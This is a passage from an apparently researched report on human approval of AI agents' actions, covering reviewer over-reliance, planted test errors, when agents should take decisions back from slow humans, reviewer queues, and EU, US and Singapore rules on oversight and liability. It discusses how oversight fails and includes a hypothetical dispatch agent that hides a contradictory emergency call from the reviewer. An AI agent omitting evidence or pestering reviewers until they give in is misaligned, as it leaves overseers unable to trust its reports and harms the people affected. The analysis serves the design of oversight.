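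The calculation assumes that the errors the reviewer catches are, on average, as harmful as those they miss. If the manager notices misspelt supplier names but not incompatible connectors, a detection rate of 50% will overstate the gate's value. A wrong rejection may also do little harm if the agent can answer the manager's objection within a minute.

### Ways to improve review

The evidence is mixed on the most obvious remedy, giving reviewers more explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, although this is a correlation across experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

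*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, offers a way to reconcile such findings. It reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, and can otherwise increase it. A paragraph on why a supplier is suitable gives the manager little to check. If the system instead shows a photograph of the connector on the company's circuit board beside the one in the supplier's data sheet, the manager can compare them in seconds.

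Evidence helps reviewers most when it can contradict the agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants readily noticed faulty code when they saw it fail a test. A company could therefore use separate software to check each proposed part against the company's engineering records and show any mismatch at the top of the evidence package. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had real sources, but the AI had selected them. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that doctors made fewer mistakes about when to trust an AI system if it used tools and showed its steps than if it only reasoned. No study described here has tested whether reviewers at an approval gate catch more errors when someone other than the agent chooses the evidence.

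The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Likewise, a manager reviewing an order for 400 controllers is more likely to reduce it to 300 if they can edit the number in the request than if they have to reject the order and write a justification.

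In the Swedish dispatch trial, dispatchers followed the software about equally often whether or not it marked its choice as high confidence. The label was useful information, since the software's choices were right in an estimated 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of the others.

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the agents' answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, though. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. A 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not prove better than the AI alone.

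This remedy is also slow, because the reviewer has to repeat part of the work. A manager could reasonably do it for one emergency purchase a month by noting a preferred supplier and a maximum price before opening the proposal. Doing so for hundreds of routine orders would cancel most of the benefit of having agents.

**Planted test errors.** A company can insert known errors among the real recommendations to measure how many the reviewers catch and to keep the reviewers alert. Anthropic's dangerous commands were a test of this kind, and they were safe because the software changed only the text testers saw. There is only indirect evidence that planted errors improve attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds more widely,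 the effect of a planted error may wear off almost at once.

The effect of feedback might last longer. After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They had also had more practice by then, and every group received feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

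A company that plants errors to measure how many its reviewers catch would need nearly 100 of them to estimate a detection rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points. Adding that many to 1,000 recommendations with 20 real errors would raise the error rate from 2% to about 11%, and reviewers would probably check more carefully than they normally do. Spreading the planted errors over a year would keep the error rate closer to normal.

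**A narrower task for the reviewer.** In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when each handled a different part of the task. The researchers caution that this is a correlation that experiments would have to confirm. In the port closure, this division would mean leaving the recorded facts to software and asking the manager only about matters the records don't cover, such as a known problem with the supplier.

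## When to wait for a person: deadlines and workload

Even a perfect review is useless if it arrives after the stock has sold out or the fire has crossed the road. Many agents, however, don't need to respond quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that only 5 of its 20 interview cases needed a real-time response. These figures describe how long people will wait for an agent, but work that can wait minutes for an agent can probably wait a few more for a reviewer. Waiting for a reviewer is harder when delay quickly causes harm or when one person has to answer many agents.

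### How long to wait for one answer

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed the theory of transfer-of-control strategies. Their model uses four quantities:

- the quality of the decision each party would make, averaged over the possible outcomes, so that it includes the cost of mistakes
- the chance that each party will have replied by a given time
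- the cost of delay up to that time
- the cost and effect of buying more time, for example by postponing a meeting

Each strategy is a string of letters. Under A, the agent decides at once. Under H, the agent hands the decision to a human and waits as long as it takes. Under HA, the agent decides if the human hasn't done so within a time limit, which H(5)A sets at five minutes. D stands for an action that buys time, so under HDHA the agent asks the human, buys time, waits again, and then decides if the human still hasn't.

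The score of a strategy is the average quality of the decision minus the average cost of delay. For HA with a time limit T, that is

score = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and W(t) is the harm caused by delay.

Suppose several manufacturers are trying to buy the competing supplier's last controllers. The manager's decision is worth 100 points and the agent's 70, because the manager knows which customers can wait. The manager's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four minutes, so a reply in the next minute is equally likely however long the agent has already waited. As other buyers take the stock, a delay of t minutes lowers the value of either decision by t² points, which is 1 point after one minute and 16 after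 four.

| Strategy | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent orders at once | 70 |
| H | The agent waits until the manager replies | 68 |
| H(3.75)A | The agent waits up to 3.75 minutes, then decides | 80.5 |
| H(3.75)DH(3.75)A | As above, but the agent first buys a second wait for 5 points | 82.7 |

H does slightly worse than A, although the manager decides better than the agent. The average of t² is 32 for these reply times, and much of that comes from a few very slow replies, which HA avoids. The manager answers within 3.75 minutes in 61% of cases, so HA's average quality is 88.2, and its delay subtracts only 7.7 points.

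The agent should take over at 3.75 minutes because waiting any longer would lose more than it gains. The manager replies at a rate of one quarter per minute, and a reply improves the decision by 30 points, so waiting gains 7.5 points per minute. After t minutes, delay loses 2t points per minute. At two minutes the loss is 4 points per minute, so the agent should keep waiting, but at five minutes it is 10, so the agent should already have taken over. The gain and loss are equal when 2t = 7.5, or t = 3.75. In general, the agent should take over when the marginal loss from delay equals the reply rate times the improvement from a reply.

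The last row of the table adds a D action. At 3.75 minutes the agent pays the supplier a deposit, which subtracts 5 points and resets the delay clock to zero. The deposit would still be worthwhile if it subtracted up to about 10.5 points. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. It makes little difference when the manager is about to answer anyway, or is on a plane and can't reply.

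A time limit isn't always useful. If delay lost a steady 5 points per minute, each minute of waiting would gain 7.5 points and lose 5, so the agent should wait indefinitely. At a steady loss of 10 points per minute, it shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when the loss from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

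Silence is often a sign that no reply is coming. Suppose there is an even chance that the manager is on a plane and can't answer. After four minutes without a reply, the chance that the manager is at their desk falls from 50% to 27%. Under this assumption, the best time to switch is about 1.5 minutes instead of 3.75.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed their model after simpler rules failed in their own office, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. A system there called Electric Elves gave each researcher a software agent named Friday. The agents rescheduled meetings, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better, but the other attendees were in the meeting room waiting for an answer.

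In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, and then waited indefinitely. When no answer came, colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, which made the strategy H(5)A. This helped, but when one user didn't reply in time, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

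A fixed limit of five minutes did not account for how bad a wrong decision would be or how likely the user was to reply. Users took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. Scerri and colleagues scored three strategies in several situations, with a penalty for delay that grew exponentially. The agent could decide alone (A), wait for the user to decide (H), or ask the user and then decide itself if no reply came in time (HA). For a small meeting with the user in the office, A scored 14.8, H scored −277 and HA scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, A and HA both scored 14.6, so asking the user first did not improve the score.

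The final version planned ahead, choosing a strategy based on the user's location, the type of meeting and how harmful each possible mistake would be. It also penalized a fourth postponement so heavily that Friday would never choose it. As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increased, the calculated plans had Friday ask the user more often at first, because its mistakes became more serious, and then less often, because it couldn't risk a slow reply.

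Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the serious mistakes didn't recur and that the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is useful evidence from daily work, but the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and the study had no comparison group. Some users also changed their behaviour, arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

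### If nobody answers

Under HA, approval is no longer mandatory. In the example, the agent places 39% of the orders without the manager's consent. A company that wants to keep approval mandatory can replace the final A with a safe default, such as holding the order.

Suppose that holding the order is worth 50 points, because the company can try again tomorrow at a higher price. The best strategy is then to wait up to 6.25 minutes for an answer and hold the order if none comes. This strategy scores 74.7, compared with 80.5 for HA, so keeping the gate lowers the average score by 5.8 points per decision. This strategy still does better than waiting indefinitely. If holding were worth more than the agent's 70 points, the company would lose nothing by keeping the gate.

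The agent's average of 70 points could come from scoring 100 in nine cases out of ten and −200 in the tenth. A company that couldn't survive many losses of that size might sensibly prefer a steady 50 from the hold.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in time. In one example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds, then denies it if nobody has reviewed it. Besanson argues that allowing the action instead would make the review meaningless whenever reviewers were busy. A developer's blog post about Microsoft's Agent Framework, *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), states the same rule: "Silence is not consent." In its sample application, a refusal also stays in force for the rest of the user's request, and the software limits how often the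 model can ask again. Without such a limit, an agent could keep asking until a tired manager gave in.

Refusing by default works for purchases that can wait, but not for sending the first ambulance to an emergency, so designers need to set the default for each type of action. The Electric Elves let users set some of these rules themselves. A user could forbid Friday from acting alone in particular circumstances, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, and the planning software then found the best strategy that obeyed the rule.

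A time limit is easy to build. In Microsoft's Durable Task software, a workflow starts a timer and waits for the person's answer, and the next step depends on whether the answer arrives before the timer runs out. One example gives a user 90 seconds to enter a code from a text message. A Microsoft extension brings this software to Agent Framework, where it supports approvals in long-running workflows with several agents.

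### Tests with teams of agents

The Electric Elves mostly dealt with one user and one decision at a time. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) tested similar strategies with a team of simulated fire engines in a system called DEFACTO. As fires spread through a city, the agents could decide which engine should go to which fire, leave every decision to a person, or pass the tasks they couldn't handle to the person.

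Three people took part. Each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, trying three strategies three times each with 4, 6 and 10 engines. With 4 engines, strategies that involved the person saved more buildings than the agents did alone. With 10 engines, the agents alone did best for two of the three people. For two people, the strategies that combined agents and a person saved fewer buildings with 6 engines than with 4, although the agents alone improved with more engines.

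Schurr and colleagues suggest that a person can direct only a limited number of fire engines well, however many are available. That is plausible, but three participants are far too few to show where the limit lies. Every run also started with the same fires in the same places, so the participants could have learned the scenario. The software is more than twenty years old, and none of the strategies had the agents take a decision back from a slow human. Designers should treat the experiment as a warning that adding a person can make a team worse, and test for this in their own systems.

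A follow-up, *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), calculated when six fire-engine agents should take a decision back from a human. If the human needed about three seconds to decide, the agents should take it back 3.6 seconds before the deadline. When the agents thought the human had made a mistake, using the remaining time to resolve the disagreement saved more buildings over 50 runs than always obeying or always overruling the human. The advantage shrank as resolving the disagreement took longer. The human in these tests was a program, and the researchers assumed that half of the agents' objections were useful.

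*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) reports two experiments, with 12 and then 18 participants, in which one person supervised 200 simulated robots searching for missing hikers. The robots controlled their own search pattern, the supervisor controlled it, or they shared control. Shared control gave the best results overall, although supervisors with sole control found about as many hikers. When the supervisor had sole control in the second experiment, the robots sat idle 18% of the time because they had finished a task and the supervisor hadn't given them another. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that agents need to be able to make progress without waiting for a person.

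### A test with language-model agents

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied this question with agents that ran on gpt-6.1-sol. Each of four agents had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver in time, but none had been told the delivery deadline. An agent could search old documents for the deadline, ask a human, or do work that didn't depend on it, such as calculating costs. All four agents shared one human, who could answer only one question per period.

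The agents made every supplier choice correctly, so the methods differed only in how well they coordinated the searches and questions. The human was simulated by a script that always gave the right answer. When this simulated human was always available and searching was expensive, asking every question was as good as the researchers' method. When the simulated human was available only a quarter of the time and searching was cheap, their method cost 27% less on average than always asking. That comparison used only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between sets.

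The mathematical results are more general. One is that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. The busy agent loses little by waiting for a reply, since it can work in the meantime, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. If it finds the answer before the human gets to the question, it can withdraw it. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would discourage asking early.

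These were requests for information, though, which an agent can sometimes find elsewhere, such as a delivery date in last year's orders. An agent that needs the manager's approval has to wait for it, but it can use the time to get a second quote or check the connector, as long as it updates the request if the facts change.

Scerri and colleagues' equations assume that the agent can decide instantly, which isn't true of language models. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how quickly language models responded to commands for a humanoid robot. Three commercial models typically took about four to six seconds, and a small model on a local computer took just over one. One safety test allowed half a second, and the paper concludes that simple, predictable software on the robot must handle such emergencies. Handing a decision from a slow human to a language model helps only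 if the model has enough time left to answer.

### When requests form a queue

The worked example assumed that the manager replies in four minutes on average, but the reply time depends on how many other requests are waiting. Suppose that a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes, and that both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. The average time from a request's arrival to its decision is then

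1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

With 12 requests arriving an hour, the average time from arrival to the end of review is 7.5 minutes. With 18, it is 30 minutes. A 50% increase in requests quadruples the time, although each review still takes three minutes. At 20 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a more general formula, in which the wait also depends on how much review times vary. The three right-hand columns of this table all have an average review time of three minutes.

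| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Every review takes 3 minutes | Random review times | 90% take 1 minute, 10% take 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 5 min | 7.5 min | 14 min |
| 15 | 75% | 7.5 min | 12 min | 26 min |
| 18 | 90% | 17 min | 30 min | 71 min |
| 19 | 95% | 32 min | 60 min | 146 min |

The last column may be the most realistic for purchase approvals, since most orders are routine but a few need phone calls. A company that knows only the average review time could badly underestimate the wait.

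A designer should ask what share of requests will miss the deadline, because many can miss it even when the average wait is short enough. Besanson recommends comparing the expected wait with the time in which the company can still undo the action cheaply. With 12 arrivals an hour and random review times, the average wait of 7.5 minutes is within Besanson's ten-minute limit, but 26% of requests would take longer than ten minutes. With 18 arrivals an hour, 72% would. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten it for the others.

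The queue also changes how long an agent should wait for a person to make a single urgent decision. If the manager's average reply time rises from 4 minutes to 7.5, the agent in the worked example should wait only 2 minutes before it takes over, and HA scores 73.7. If the reply time is 30 minutes, the agent should wait 30 seconds, and HA scores 70.2, barely more than if the agent had never asked, so the approval gate does little more than delay the agent's decision.

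Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because every extra minute on one case delays all the others. In their model, which they don't test in a workplace, the reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk cases through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. Some of the missed errors then come back as extra work. Suppose a purchase always takes exactly ten minutes to arrange by hand, while reviewing an agent's proposal takes three, but one proposal in ten causes an hour of corrections. The average work per purchase falls only from ten minutes to nine. With five purchases an hour, the average wait before someone starts on a case rises from 25 minutes to 67.5, because the occasional hour of corrections holds up everything behind it.

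### Ways to shorten the wait

**More reviewers.** When one reviewer is nearly overloaded, adding a second cuts the average time to a decision by much more than half. With 18 requests an hour, two reviewers who share one queue would decide a request about 3.8 minutes after it arrives, on average, compared with 30 minutes for one reviewer. With 36 requests an hour, the average would be about 16 minutes if they shared a queue and 30 minutes if each had a separate queue of 18 an hour, because sharing prevents one reviewer from sitting idle while the other has requests waiting. The second reviewer must have the authority and knowledge to decide, which may be hard to arrange for specialised purchases.

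**Priorities.** Suppose that 3 of the 18 requests each hour are urgent and a single reviewer always takes those next. Urgent requests would take about 6 minutes on average instead of 30, while the others would take 35. This works only if most requests aren't urgent, so agents shouldn't be free to decide which of their own requests are urgent.

Wang and colleagues show that if every request needs the person, the agents have nothing else to do, and all answers take equally long, the person should first answer the request for which delay does the most harm. The best order is less obvious when agents might find some answers themselves. In one of their examples, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably need the person. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that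 only the person can resolve, the person should answer B before A, because A's agent can search while the person deals with B. Scoring each task separately therefore cannot always give the right order.

**Batching.** A manager could review all requests at the start of each hour instead of responding to each one as it arrives. With 12 requests an hour, the session would take 36 minutes and leave 24 free of interruptions. The manager could also notice that several small orders to one supplier add up to a large one. But the average time to a decision would rise from 7.5 minutes to about 50, so batching suits only requests that can wait. A long run of approvals may also make the manager less attentive. Wang and colleagues point out that people often check in and answer several questions at once, so agents should have their questions ready when the session starts.

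A company can also limit how much work reaches a reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. During a port closure, for example, the company could pause the agents that reorder office supplies so the manager has time for the controllers.

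To set that maximum, a company needs to measure more than how long a person takes to reply. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that, for agents a person supervises and can take over from, companies record the time until the person acknowledges the handoff, the time until they have competent control, and what the agent does in between. A manager who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds has replied quickly but may not have read the proposal. In the worked example, the manager's decision was worth 100 points however fast it came. If a rushed decision is worth only 75, waiting for it gains 1.25 points per minute, and the agent should take over after about 40 seconds.

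## Responsibility and the law

Suppose the man from the earlier example collapses on the stairs in a European city where agents prepare each emergency call for a dispatcher. The first call gets the highest priority. When a neighbour rings to say that the man tripped and is talking, the agents propose a lower priority. A third caller has meanwhile reported that the man has turned grey and stopped answering, but one agent files that call as a duplicate and leaves it out of the evidence package. The dispatcher approves the lower priority after twelve seconds, the ambulance turns round to go to another patient, and the man dies.

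The dispatcher's name is on the approval, but a company built the agents and the emergency service chose to use them. Laws on AI give both organisations duties, though these laws mostly don't settle who must pay compensation.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a *provider* is an organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and a *deployer* is one that uses it. In this case the software company is the provider and the emergency service is the deployer. Both have duties about human oversight if the system is "high-risk", a legal category for certain uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

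The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* deals mainly with design. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
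- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

The dispatcher would therefore need a way to keep the ambulance on its course despite the agents' proposal. The duty about automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of errors. Training also didn't prevent automation bias among the doctors in the Pakistan trial.

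None of this requires a person to approve each action, because a human on the loop can also override or stop a system. The only rule in Article 14 that resembles an approval requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from this double check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

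The European Commission's edition of *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the emergency service. The service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't define "support", which could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the calls. The service must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

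Deployers also have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Seattle's residents learned from a newspaper that software was being used on their 911 calls, whereas a European service would have to tell callers itself. Article 26 doesn't specify how to do this during an emergency such as a cardiac arrest.

Before first using the system, a public body must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide to the original act by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The emergency service would therefore have a document, written before the man's death, setting out what it expected its dispatchers to do.

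### Which systems the duties cover

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), quotes the entry on systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls". That entry also covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a dispatcher makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it doesn't change the system's purpose. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, a description that closely fits the software in the Copenhagen trial. Software that only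 transcribes calls is not on the list.

The act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so a provider might argue that an agent that only sorts out duplicate calls is exempt. Under the Commission's draft, the exemption doesn't apply if the agent's work feeds into the decision. The draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. BSA, a software industry group, objects that this abandons the act's focus on the risk of each use. The dispatch case supports the Commission, because a clerical step determined what the dispatcher saw. The draft still allows exemptions for procedural components that are separate and don't materially influence individual cases.

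The boundary is less clear for wildfires. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it makes clear recommendations about how many staff to send, even though people make the decision. Chen and colleagues' system for staffing wildfires would probably qualify. But the Commission would exempt a system that analyses weather risks to help officials station crews in advance, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its work. Human review can help to show that a task is only preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a system just by adding a reviewer.

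An ordinary supply-chain planner is usually outside Annex III. Its infrastructure entry covers only safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft guidelines, the component must directly protect people or property by protecting the infrastructure itself. The operator must also be one that an EU country has formally identified as critical. The agents that buy motor controllers for a factory meet neither condition. They would probably still be outside Annex III if a water company used them to order spare pumps, but software that monitors the company's water pressure could be a safety component.

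The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists software that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability. The same page places anomaly detection outside the high-risk category if a human operator checks the results. Many real systems would fit both descriptions.

A supply-chain system can also be high-risk because of how it treats workers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, gives the example of software that allocates delivery slots using measures of reliability. A logistics company whose agents score individual drivers could therefore have these duties even if it considers the software a planning tool.

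The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When the EU duties start

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

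The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on Annex III systems, including emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because there weren't enough technical standards to help providers show that they comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

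According to the European Commission's draft, a system already in use before the cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public dispatch centre with an older system may therefore have several more years to comply.

Providers and deployers already have an AI literacy duty, which Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as a duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. If the man on the stairs died today, investigators could ask whether the service had taken such measures, but Articles 14 and 26 would not yet bind the service. National laws on negligence, health care and employment would still apply.

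### Rules in the United States and Singapore

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and ensure suitable human oversight. The system must also have a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the rules unless they grant a waiver.

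The memorandum binds the agencies but not cities or private companies. It would apply to a federal disaster agency that used agents to assign rescue teams, but not to Seattle's 911 centre.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, but unlike the other two it deals specifically with agents. It recommends limiting in advance what agents can do, dividing responsibility clearly among the organisations involved, and choosing checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works in practice.

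| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Federal agencies | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Is it binding? | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for new dispatch systems | Yes, for those agencies | No |
| Must a person approve every action? | No | No | No, but it recommends approval at chosen checkpoints |
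| Does it cover a city's dispatch centre? | Yes, in the EU | No | Only if the centre adopts it |

An emergency service that requires approval every time a call's priority is lowered would therefore go further than any of these rules. It would also need its own policy on what the dispatcher must see before approving the change.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person can take the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

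One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. Operators made mistakes in both accidents, but the design of the system helped cause those mistakes and attracted less of the blame.

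Blame can fall on the wrong person without anyone planning it. Investigators and reporters can easily identify the last person who touched the controls, while hundreds of people may have made the design choices years earlier. Elish's argument rests on a few detailed cases, so it shows how this can happen but not how often it does. An approval gate creates the same conditions by attaching one person's name to the work of many agents.

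Supporters of human approval can reply that responsibility is even harder to trace without a named decision-maker. If the agents had lowered the priority themselves, the software company could blame the service's settings, and the service could blame the software. A dispatcher with enough time, the relevant information and the authority to refuse can explain the decision, and others can judge the explanation.

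This reply is convincing when all three conditions hold. The dispatcher in the example had authority but lacked the third call, and may have lacked time. Investigators can start with the dispatcher, but it would be unfair to stop there. Whoever could have supplied the missing conditions is responsible for their absence, usually the provider for the information and the service for the time.

Naming one person as responsible can also distort that person's decisions. A dispatcher who expects to be blamed for wrongly downgrading a call may refuse to downgrade any, even when another patient needs the ambulance more.

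### Who could answer for the wrong priority

The EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations and penalties for breaking them. Compensation depends largely on other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and a victim who proves that a defect caused the harm doesn't also have to prove negligence. Courts in different countries could still reach different results.

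**The provider** could be held responsible for the agent that discarded the third call. Investigators would want to know whether the company had tested the agent with contradictory calls, and whether the screen showed that the agent had merged or removed any. A line such as "three calls, one hidden as a duplicate" might have prompted the dispatcher to check. Without such a line, the company would struggle to show that its design let the dispatcher detect the fault and interpret the proposal correctly. The test results, instructions for use and version history would all be relevant evidence.

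**The emergency service** could be held responsible for the conditions in which the dispatcher worked. Its staffing records and the length of the queue would show whether the dispatcher could have taken longer than twelve seconds. Training records would show whether dispatchers knew that the agents could hide a call. Earlier complaints would be especially important, because the service would have a weaker defence if it knew about the problem and kept using the system. If the service had built the agents itself from a general-purpose model, it would probably have the provider's duties too.

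The dispatcher could be responsible for failing to notice or do what a competent dispatcher would have with the same screen and workload. If the service's protocol required a callback before any downgrade, skipping it could be a serious failure. But if the protocol allowed a downgrade on the neighbour's word and the screen showed no sign of a third call, the approval may have been reasonable.

| What the records show | Who has most to explain |
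|---|---|
| The agent hid the third call and the screen gave no sign of it | The provider |
| The provider supplied a list of hidden calls, but the service switched it off | The emergency service |
| The dispatcher had a dozen requests waiting and nobody to share them with | The emergency service |
| The third call was on the screen, marked as contradictory, and the dispatcher had time to read it | The dispatcher |

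The first and third rows could both be true, and then the provider and the service would share responsibility. Investigators would also have to establish whether the error caused the death. The case that it did would be much stronger if the ambulance was two minutes away when it turned round than if it was twenty minutes away.

A copy of the evidence package, like the one guarded commits preserve, would contain only two of the three calls, so on its own it would make the downgrade look well founded. To find the omission, investigators would need the recordings of all three calls and the messages between the agents, including the one that marked the third call as a duplicate.

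The service may not have those messages, because Article 26 requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control, and the provider may hold the rest on its own servers. Its contract with the provider should therefore give it access to them. Six months may also be too short, because a family could easily take longer to learn about the third call.
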